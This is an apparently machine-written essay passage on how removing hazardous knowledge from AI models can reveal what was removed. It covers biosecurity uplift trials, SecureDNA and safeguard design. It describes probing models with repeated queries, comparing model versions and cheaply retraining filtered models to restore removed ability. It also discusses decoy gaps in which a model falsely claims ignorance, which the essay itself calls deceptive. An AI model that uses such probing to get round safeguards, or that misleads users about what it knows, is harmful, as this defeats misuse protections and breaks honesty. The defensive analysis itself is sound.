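Models trained only on old text may offer a closer comparison with filtering a whole subject. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion weights, trained on writing from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the project's bigger question is whether such a model could anticipate later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity. Success would be striking evidence that a model can rebuild missing knowledge. But physics theories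 are a favorable case, because Einstein did much of the work by reasoning, while many other discoveries needed measurements that nobody had yet made.

### How far the comparison with tables goes

Deep unlearning closely resembles complementary suppression, in which a statistical office blanks harmless numbers to protect a sensitive one. The four ways to hide Ann's relationship to Ben are like different patterns of blanks, and finding the minimum cut is like the office's search for the pattern that loses the least information.

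Readers who knew that the office had hidden as little information as possible could use this to rule out some of the hidden values. A minimum cut might have the same weakness. An outsider who knew that the developer had used one, and who noticed several missing facts about one family, might work out which relationship those facts had supported. None of these experiments tested for this.

The comparison is imperfect because any reader could find the exact hidden number in the table of three villages by subtraction, while related facts usually only make some answers more likely than others. Even the family rules have exceptions, since Carl's wife could be Ben's stepmother and Dora could be his half-sister.

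Several weak clues can together support a confident guess. By Bayes' rule, a clue that is three times as likely when a guess is true as when it is false triples the odds of the guess. Suppose an outsider thinks velmer is equally likely to be made from honey, apples or pears, so the odds for honey are 1 to 2. The model reveals that velmer makers buy from beekeepers. If this is true of 90% of honey drinks and 30% of fruit drinks, the odds triple and the outsider's confidence in honey rises from 33% to 60%. The model also reveals that velmer was once taxed as mead. If this is true of 80% of honey drinks and 5% of fruit drinks, confidence rises to 96%. The second step assumes that the clues are independent. If tax collectors classed drinks as mead because their makers bought from beekeepers, the second clue would raise confidence much less.

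From these clues, the outsider can be nearly certain of the main ingredient but can't tell how much honey to use or how long to ferment it. If the full recipe has 20 details and the outsider has a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Some details may be impossible to deduce because they depend on practical know-how that nobody wrote down.

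A better reader can also get more out of the same facts. When the totals allow any number from 0 to 15, no amount of intelligence will narrow the range without further information. With related facts, a more capable person or model may notice a connection that everyone else missed. The definition used by Wei and colleagues allows for this. A method succeeds if

f(G, e) ≤ γ

where G is what the model retains, e is the target fact, f is a particular judge's rating of how well G supports e, and γ is the highest acceptable rating. The same model could pass with today's judge and fail with next year's. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

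A statistical office is also often the only source of its numbers, whereas a model is one source among many. Anyone can read in a Harry Potter novel that Ron and Ginny have the same father, even if a developer has removed that fact from a model. If the facts that support a piece of hazardous knowledge are in ordinary textbooks, removing them from a model takes useful information away from students and does little to stop an expert who owns the books. It could do more to stop someone who lacks the expertise to connect the facts and relies on the model to do so.

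## How much the signal helps someone seeking the hazard

Someone who discovers that a model lacks knowledge of a subject governments already list as dangerous has learned almost nothing. The argument that removal backfires therefore holds only if the trace it leaves helps an outsider get further than they would without it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, apply a similar test to research findings. They consider a finding highly risky only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available.

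### Listed and unlisted hazards

Governments publish lists of the biological agents and toxins they control, researchers publish tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, and developers announce the broad areas they restrict. For anything these sources cover, a gap in the model's knowledge mostly confirms what an outsider could have looked up.

Suppose a model has knowledge gaps on every hazardous topic and on 1% of harmless ones. An outsider who has read an official list is already 99% confident that a listed topic is hazardous, and finding a gap there raises that confidence to 99.99%.

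Now suppose that 1 of 1,000 unlisted topics is hazardous and only the developer knows which. The model has gaps at about 11 of these topics, including the hazardous one, so finding a gap raises the outsider's confidence that a topic is hazardous from 0.1% to 9%. The outsider would investigate 6 topics on average instead of 500, and the gap could be the first public hint that the hazard exists. Ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge would again make the hazard somewhat harder to find. If the model had gaps at 20% of the harmless topics, the outsider's confidence would rise to only 0.5%, and the search would take about 100 topics.

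Even a signal about a broad, well-known category can help people who had overlooked that category. Lewis and colleagues write that Western countries' public rejection of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol convinced Japan that such weapons were useful, and that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own program. But those signals came from governments and were far more prominent than a gap in a model's knowledge.

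### Recognizing an unlisted hazard

A shortlist of six topics helps only someone who can tell which of them is dangerous. The closest evidence on this is Esvelt (2025), *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Shortly before scientists first publicly described a biological threat, Esvelt, who already knew of it, gave 12 people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen in the relevant scenario. Ten could use Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, and web search, while two had only web search.

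The question named the subject, so the participants knew where to look, but they still didn't recognize the threat. The group with the model scored about 28 out of 100 and the other two people about 43, while an old magazine article on the subject scored 36. The model often misled people with a false but reassuring claim. Esvelt then questioned the same model while trying not to give anything away, and its summary scored 80.

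This suggests that a location is not enough, even for trained biologists. However, the participants didn't know that anyone considered the subject dangerous. They would have learned that from a marked gap, and might have been slower to accept the model's reassurance. They would still have known much less than Esvelt, who had helped write the report describing the threat. The study was very small, covered a single threat and didn't involve removal, so it can't show how much a gap would have helped. Esvelt expects that later models may be able to explain such threats to experts who have never heard of them.

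### What the outsider still needs

An outsider who finds the location still needs the content, a way to verify it, and the skill and materials to use it. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle. A single piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most. That piece may be practical know-how that nobody has written down.

Suppose someone wants to brew velmer but doesn't know which of many drinks to look into. They have a 1% chance of picking the right one, then a 10% chance of finding the recipe, a 20% chance of confirming that it is correct and a 10% chance of brewing it successfully. Their overall chance is 0.002%. If a gap in the model's knowledge raises the first figure to 50%, the overall chance rises to 0.1%. That is still low because of the later obstacles, but it is 50 times as high as before. How much this matters depends on how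 hard those obstacles are, which several recent trials have tried to measure.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modeled a procedure with both beneficial and harmful uses. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

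Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups knew what they had to produce and had a fully equipped laboratory, so the low completion rates are good evidence that knowing the goal isn't enough for most novices to achieve it.

These results are weaker evidence that AI doesn't help. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times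 as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's ability to use them keep improving. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR (2026), an evaluation group with a researcher on the trial. It is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

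### Would newer models help more?

Researchers at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and at RAND went back to the participants' chats and notebooks to find out why the models had helped so little. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a task in which people had to choose the right materials from a stock before doing the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

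But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and used them. Only 29 people used the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. Those 29 may also have been the most capable participants, in which case the others would have done worse. Still, the models' bad advice clearly caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit.

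The benefit is already large on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. These tasks mostly test whether someone can get the content right, which is what a model can help with most directly.

In a newer and larger trial at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026) had 527 non-experts write plans in four areas, using either a search engine or an unreleased model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which people had used the model. The model met the researchers' preset criteria for material help in only one area, radiological, and helped least in biology. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert opinions about what would have worked. The researchers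 assigned everyone a scenario, so this trial, like the one by Hong and colleagues, tested what people can do after they have a location.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weaker barrier than it looks, because people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, although the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. If they are right, the barrier is lowest for known hazards, where others have already written down what can go wrong. A hazard that only the developer has recognized has no such instructions, so anyone pursuing it would need much more of that judgment. Anthropic made a similar distinction in September 2026, when it judged that its newest model could help with known weapons but couldn't replace the rare expertise that limits new ones.

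Knowing where to look would therefore probably be most useful to experts who lack only that. Hong's and Gupta's trials studied novices, and Esvelt's 12 biologists had only an hour.

### Where the census comparison fails

The census shows how outsiders can recover hidden numbers, but it is a poorer guide to how much harm follows, because a low success rate is less reassuring for hazardous knowledge. An attack that exposes the census records of 1% of a town's residents leaves the other 99% with their privacy. But if only one of 100 people trying to recover a piece of hazardous knowledge succeeds, that person could still harm thousands of others or pass the knowledge on.

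Hazardous knowledge is also easier to verify than someone's census answers, at least in principle. An attacker who guesses a neighbor's answers usually can't check them without asking the neighbor, but an outsider can test a general fact because it is true for everyone. How much this helps depends on the subject. People can often test a claim about software on their own computer, while testing a claim about biology may require a laboratory, months of work and some risk of injury or discovery. A gap in the model's knowledge is therefore more useful to an outsider in cybersecurity, although software companies can make the knowledge worthless by fixing the flaw.

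Two other differences make the signal less dangerous. First, unlike a statistical office, a developer is rarely the only source of the hidden information, so a gap adds less to what people can already find out. Second, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards when it learns that a gap is too revealing. The Census Bureau can't recall tables that people have copied, so it has to protect them against methods that nobody has invented yet. But a developer can't make people forget what they have noticed, and it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

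As with the census, we need a baseline to judge how much the signal helps. But for hazardous knowledge, the baseline includes every library and every other AI model, and it changes whenever a company releases a new model.

### A marked gap or silence

Developers who restrict their models argue that denying detailed help is worth the visible restrictions. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in these areas can apply to use the less restricted Mythos. Gupta and colleagues give some evidence that safeguards work. After Amazon trained the model to resist radiological misuse and updated its content filter, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds.

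Esvelt proposes extending protection to hazards the public doesn't know about. Developers would invite biologists with private concerns to test new models, and would add protective measures if a model could reason about the threat. Those measures might then leave a noticeable gap that reveals the threat.

The opposing view is that silence may be safer when a hazard is rare and nobody else has recognized it. Lewis and colleagues come closest to this view, though they were writing about scientific publishing. Like Bostrom, they warn that trying to keep something secret too late can show malicious people what experts fear most. They suggest, as one alternative, not drawing attention to a harmful use that readers could infer from a discovery. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to leave the knowledge in the model and say nothing.

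The choice depends on two ratios. A visible removal reduces the expected number of successful misusers if

(people who look with the gap ÷ people who look without it) < (chance of success with the model's help ÷ chance without it)

People who want a listed hazard already know where to look, so the signal from removing it helps them little. Removal therefore improves safety whenever the model would have given them useful assistance.

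For an unrecognized hazard, the signal could greatly increase the number of people looking for it. Suppose that only 2 malicious people would think of the hazard on their own, and that each has a 50% chance of success with the model's help. On average, 1 succeeds. If a marked gap draws the attention of 40 people, but the model refuses to help and each has only a 1% chance of succeeding with other sources, the average falls to 0.4. Removal is still better, even though 20 times as many people are looking. But if another company's model would help those 40 people just as well, the average rises to 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured for a real hazard how much a marked gap increases the number of people looking or how much removal lowers their chance of success.

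Silence therefore looks best when other models would readily explain the hazard to anyone who knew to ask. It also depends on the developer's own model not raising the subject with someone who doesn't know about it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 didn't raise it in Esvelt's study, but that was a 2024 model, and a more capable one might make the connection and mention it unprompted.

Withholding information can also leave a mistake uncorrected. Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which scientists published a worrying discovery but withheld the key data because they believed no effective treatment existed. This severely limited how many research groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained samples, their results contradicted the claim that existing treatments didn't work.

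## Designing removal so that it gives less away

A developer removing hazardous knowledge from a model has to choose when to remove it, how much harmless material to remove with it, and what to tell the public. These choices affect how much outsiders can learn about what was removed. Few researchers have tested this effect, so much of the evidence comes from experiments on whether someone can put the knowledge back.

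### Removing knowledge before the model learns it

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove text on the riskier parts of biology. The filter that included a classifier added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never presented the options side by side, and on this the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

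The filtered models also resisted retraining on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected after training. Even harmless further training, which a company might use to adapt a model to its own work, quickly undid circuit breaking but not filtering.

This resistance is strong only compared with the alternatives. A later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that one such retraining run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think the bigger obstacle is finding good text to retrain on, since the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

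Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from proteins instead of words. A protein is a chain of building blocks, and the model learns to predict missing ones. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, using either a full public database of proteins or a version with some or all of the viral proteins removed. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of changes to a protein, scored by correlation with laboratory results (1 would be perfect). The table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest.

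| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Increasing the size of the filtered models improved their performance on viral proteins only about a third as much as usual, but improved it on other proteins nearly as much as usual. However, further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, for less than $80 in computing even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

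Apparently nobody has measured whether a filtered model looks less edited than an unlearned one. O'Brien and colleagues note that little research has examined what ignorance looks like inside a model. I expect filtering to leave fewer marks, because some unlearned models were detectable from their worse writing on unrelated subjects. In the protein study, filtering changed the probability that models gave to the correct building block of a non-viral protein by less than 1%. But small models trained without medical text sometimes gave circular or stuck answers about health, so missing knowledge can also produce odd text. Researchers could test this by running the same kind of detector that recognized unlearned models on the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

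A model can have a conspicuous gap in its knowledge even if it doesn't look edited. As the filtered protein models got larger, they improved about three times as much on non-viral proteins as on viral ones, so the contrast grew. Some of that contrast would exist without filtering, since the unfiltered models also improved a little less on viral proteins.

### How broad to make the gap

The developers of two well-known biological models disclosed that they had left out broad categories of data. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which describes the protein model usually called ESM3-open, states that the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes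 animals, plants and fungi. This made the model worse at predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

An outsider who finds that ESM3-open is bad at viruses learns only what is already in its model card. The removed category includes both viruses that worry experts and viruses that infect only bacteria, and the public description doesn't separate them.

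In the protein study, the depth of the gap was a poor guide to which viruses were most dangerous. Most of the loss was on viruses that infect people but weren't among the researchers' pathogens of concern, largely because the unfiltered models happened to be especially good at one family of them. An outsider who looked for the largest loss would have found what the unfiltered models had been best at. The depth might still give something away if a model lost the most ability on the most dangerous viruses.

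Narrow filtering seems more revealing. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the models got worse mainly at those families. This suits a developer who wants to spare harmless knowledge, but someone with an unfiltered model for comparison could probably work out which families were removed.

The same study allows a rough comparison of narrow and broad filters. For models with 650 million weights, removing viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the database and lowered the probability the models assigned to the correct building block in viral proteins by about 10%. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8% and lowered it by about 15%. The broader filter therefore removed 42 times as many proteins for about 1.6 times the effect. That looks inefficient if the only aim is to weaken the model, but more worthwhile if the developer also wants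 to hide which viruses it worries about.

Test scores don't fully measure the harm done by removal, because some people need the removed knowledge. EvolutionaryScale's announcement of ESM3 describes how two other companies gave an earlier model from the same family extra training on coronavirus proteins. Their version flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A model trained without viral proteins would probably have been a worse starting point. A broad restriction on a chatbot affects far more people, and Anthropic says it knew that its original biology block would frustrate legitimate users.

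Researchers who need a model that can work with viral proteins can often use another one. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of biological models other than large language models. A broad exclusion therefore hinders legitimate work less, but it also offers less protection, because a malicious person can switch models just as easily.

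A broad category has another advantage for language models because it is more likely to include the harmless facts from which someone could infer the hidden one. To avoid giving anything away, though, the developer should choose a category that outsiders could have predicted from public information, as with simulatable denials. It should also choose early, because if it has always restricted brewing and later adds cheese, people will wonder whether it found something hazardous about cheese.

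### Protecting the list of hazards

A public category can be vague, but a filter or classifier needs a more exact definition. A precise list of hazards is itself hazardous, because a malicious person can learn from it what experts fear and what the safeguard doesn't cover.

Companies that make DNA to order have this problem when they check orders against a database of dangerous sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free screening system meant to solve it. Baum and colleagues worry that adding a newly discovered threat to a public list would make the threat more credible.

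SecureDNA cuts each order into short pieces and scrambles each piece with a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Its database stores hazards only in scrambled form, so it can report a match without holding a readable list. Scrambling alone wouldn't be enough, because someone could scramble every possible piece and look for matches, just as they could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs.

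The scrambling therefore also requires a secret key, which the designers split among several servers so that none holds the whole key. The servers process only as many pieces as real DNA production could plausibly need. If a similar system for PINs allowed 10 attempts a day, trying them all would take nearly three years. The servers also can't read the orders, which helps protect customers' trade secrets.

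Baum and colleagues write that, by design, nobody knows the readable list. A scientist could add a new threat without the operators learning what it was. However, every hazard in the database that Baum and colleagues tested was already public. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, an independent review by Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), describes a curator who has access to the readable database. So it is unclear how fully the system achieves this secrecy in practice.

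The screening seems to interfere little with ordinary work. In a test on orders totaling 67 million letters of DNA, more than 99% of the sequences passed, and everything the system denied was closely related to a listed hazard. Laboratories with permission to work on a hazard can get an exemption.

A system's answers reveal something about what it blocks, even when its list is well hidden. Outsiders have recovered much of what some systems block, including most of the 36 topics one chatbot refused to discuss. SecureDNA relies partly on rate limits to prevent this. Sherman and colleagues found a weakness that could, in some circumstances, have let someone get around those limits, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed it.

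The SecureDNA team told the reviewers that keeping the list secret wasn't very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. The team said secrecy matters more for the few new hazards that aren't yet widely known. The reviewers still consider secrecy an important goal, and point out that a much simpler system would be enough without it. The same distinction between publicly documented and little-known hazards applies to gaps in AI models.

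A chatbot's developer can copy SecureDNA's separation between a public method and a private list. SecureDNA has published its code except for the part that generates the database, and outsiders used the code to find a flaw without needing the list. The developer can't copy the whole design, because SecureDNA looks for exact matches and people can ask about velmer in countless ways.

Data filtering also leaves behind a collection of the documents it removed, which is easy to overlook. Anyone who obtained it would have a ready-made library on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the data they removed, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld theirs along with their models and retraining code.

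### Publishing one version

In the experiments on unlearning, access to two versions of a model for comparison was often the most revealing kind. The simplest precaution is therefore to remove the knowledge before the first release, so the public has no earlier version to compare.

A developer that discovers hazardous knowledge in a model after release could wait and remove it in a major update, where thousands of other changes would help to hide the removal. The knowledge would stay available until then, so waiting makes sense only if it is less dangerous than drawing attention to the knowledge by removing it immediately. If the model is open-weight, people would still have the old version after the update.

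Publishing only one version makes it harder for other researchers to measure what the removal did. O'Brien and colleagues released both versions, which seems sensible because the knowledge they removed was fairly harmless. A developer removing dangerous knowledge could instead let a few outside researchers compare the versions on the developer's own computers.

Pairs also arise when a developer wants trusted users to keep access to the hazardous knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues mention a training technique that confines such knowledge to a small part of the weights, which the developer can cut out before release. The same training then produces both a full model and a restricted one. The two would differ in little except the removed knowledge, so anyone who obtained both would have an almost ideal comparison for working out what was removed.

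O'Brien and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs only one model. Their filtered models could use information on the removed subject when someone supplied it, so a developer could give trusted users access to a separate database of that information. The weights would never contain the knowledge, so a thief who stole them wouldn't get it. The developer would have to protect the database instead, and even with the database, the model might reason less well about a subject it hadn't been trained on.

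### Limits and charges for repeated questions

A person with access to only one version can still learn a lot by asking many questions. Suppose it takes 1,000 questions to work out what a chatbot refuses to answer, and the chatbot refuses one in five. If the developer blocks an account for the rest of the day once it gets 20 refusals, the search takes 10 days. Someone with 10 accounts could finish in one day.

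Such a limit therefore works best when people can't easily open more accounts. SecureDNA gives each DNA provider and each machine its own certificate, and its operators can look for patterns of matches that suggest somebody is probing the database. A chatbot with millions of anonymous users has no equivalent, though its developer could request identification from people who want to ask many sensitive questions.

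Charging for refused requests does even less to stop a small search, because each request costs little. Limits and charges also hinder honest researchers who want to check what a developer is blocking, so the developer should exempt those researchers. Neither measure protects an open-weight model, which people can query on their own computers as often as they like.

### Decoy gaps

A developer could also remove harmless topics purely as cover. In the example with 1,000 topics, removing 190 harmless ones along with the 10 hazardous ones meant that only 5% of the gaps were in hazardous topics.

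That protection disappears quickly if the developer chooses new decoys for each release. The hazardous topics would be missing every time, while most of the decoys would come back. If someone compared two releases, about 22% of the topics missing from both would be hazardous. With three releases, the figure would be 59%. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the same decoys permanently, so the people who use those harmless topics would never get them back.

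The decoys would also have to look like the real removals. The protein study suggests that this is difficult, because filtering reduced performance much more where the model would otherwise have done well. If the model would otherwise have done well on the hazardous topics and the decoys were obscure, outsiders might be able to tell them apart.

Honesty is a more serious problem. A developer deceives users if its model tells them that a harmless question is too dangerous to answer, or falsely claims ignorance. Anthropic had a narrower purpose when it weakened some answers without telling users, and it still had to apologize. Fortune (2026) reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and that users had already complained that year about unannounced changes to the company's coding tool.

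The developer could instead announce that it restricts some harmless topics as cover, without saying which. That would be honest, but users could not tell whether a refusal protected the public, served as a decoy or hid something embarrassing to the company. An outside auditor with the full list could check, but users would have to trust the auditor.

Removing a broad category seems better than removing random decoy topics along with the hazard. Both hide the hazard among harmless topics, but the developer can truthfully explain removing a broad category, and users can predict what the model won't know. Decoys might still make sense for a hazard that doesn't fit any reasonable category, though no published experiment seems to have tested them in a language model.

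### Testing for disclosure before release

To find out what a removal gives away, a developer could compare the model with one that never had the knowledge.

Suppose a developer has removed velmer. It gives testers a list of 100 drinks, tells them that one may be missing, and asks them to name it after questioning a model. Different groups get different models, and nobody knows which kind they have. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

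| Model the testers questioned | Testers who named velmer |
|---|---|
| Original, with nothing removed | 2% |
| Trained from scratch without velmer | 10% |
| Original after unlearning velmer | 28% |

The 2% is a baseline for lucky guesses and ordinary gaps. Missing knowledge accounts for the next 8 percentage points, and marks left by the unlearning account for the other 18. The developer could eliminate those 18 points by retraining from scratch, but to reduce the 8 points it would have to remove knowledge of more drinks. The testers should have the same kind of access as the public, which for an open-weight model includes the weights.

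Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built a test on the same principle for individual pieces of training data. They set aside candidate batches, trained a model on a randomly chosen half of them, and then unlearned that half. The auditor had to tell the unlearned batches from those never used in training. If the unlearning were perfect, the auditor would be right about half the time.

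The researchers used the auditor's success to calculate a minimum value of ε, a measure from differential privacy that is 0 when the two cases are indistinguishable. Methods with a mathematical guarantee produced very small values. Several popular shortcuts without one often produced values above 50, which means the auditor could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly. The tests used an image collection and Shakespeare's text, so they don't show how well the guaranteed methods would work on a large chatbot. A small value also doesn't prove a method is safe, because a better auditor might still find a trace.

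Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained simple detectors on this activity before and after unlearning. The detectors could often still recognize the texts that the model was supposed to have forgotten, even when its answers suggested that unlearning had worked. The more information about those texts the two versions shared, the more vulnerable the model was to known reconstruction attacks. This comparison is useful for finding leftover information, but to see what genuine ignorance would have looked like, the developer would need a third model that had never read the texts.

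Training such a model costs as much as training the original, so few developers will do it for their largest systems. They could test smaller models instead, but in the protein study the gap grew with model size, so the removal might be less visible in a small model than in a large one.

All these tests require information that the public shouldn't have. Sarmasarkar and colleagues assume an auditor who knows the training method, the starting weights and the order of the data, and who can repeat the training many times. The audit by Goel and colleagues requires the versions of the model from before and after unlearning, which a developer should avoid publishing together. An auditor also needs the list of removed topics to check that a company hasn't hidden political criticism among the hazards.

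Each additional person who has the list could leak it. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the list and both versions of the model on its own computers, and by giving each auditor only part of the list. It could publish the test method and the overall success rates without the topics. The developer should also tell auditors about any safeguards it keeps out of its public documents. In the SecureDNA review, for example, the reviewers never saw the code that monitors for suspicious behavior, and the team didn't explain that it relied heavily on this monitoring until after the reviewers had reported their findings.

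### The choices compared

| Choice | Benefit | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before training | Probably leaves fewer signs of editing, with no earlier version to compare | Also removes harmless knowledge, and changing it means retraining | Good on retained ability, none on whether the model looks edited |
| Broad public category | Hides which part worries the developer | Blocks legitimate work | Moderate, mostly from protein models |
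| Protected hazard list | Hides the exact items | Complex, and answers still leak | Moderate for DNA screening, none for chatbots |
| One public version | Prevents direct comparison | Makes outside research harder | Good, but from small models |
| Limits and charges | Slow down repeated questions | Hinder honest audits and can't protect open weights | Weak |
| Decoy gaps | Hide hazards among harmless topics | Mislead users and make the model less useful | Arithmetic only |
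| Testing against a model that never had the knowledge | Finds leaks before release | Extra training, and auditors need secrets | Good for small models, untested on the largest |
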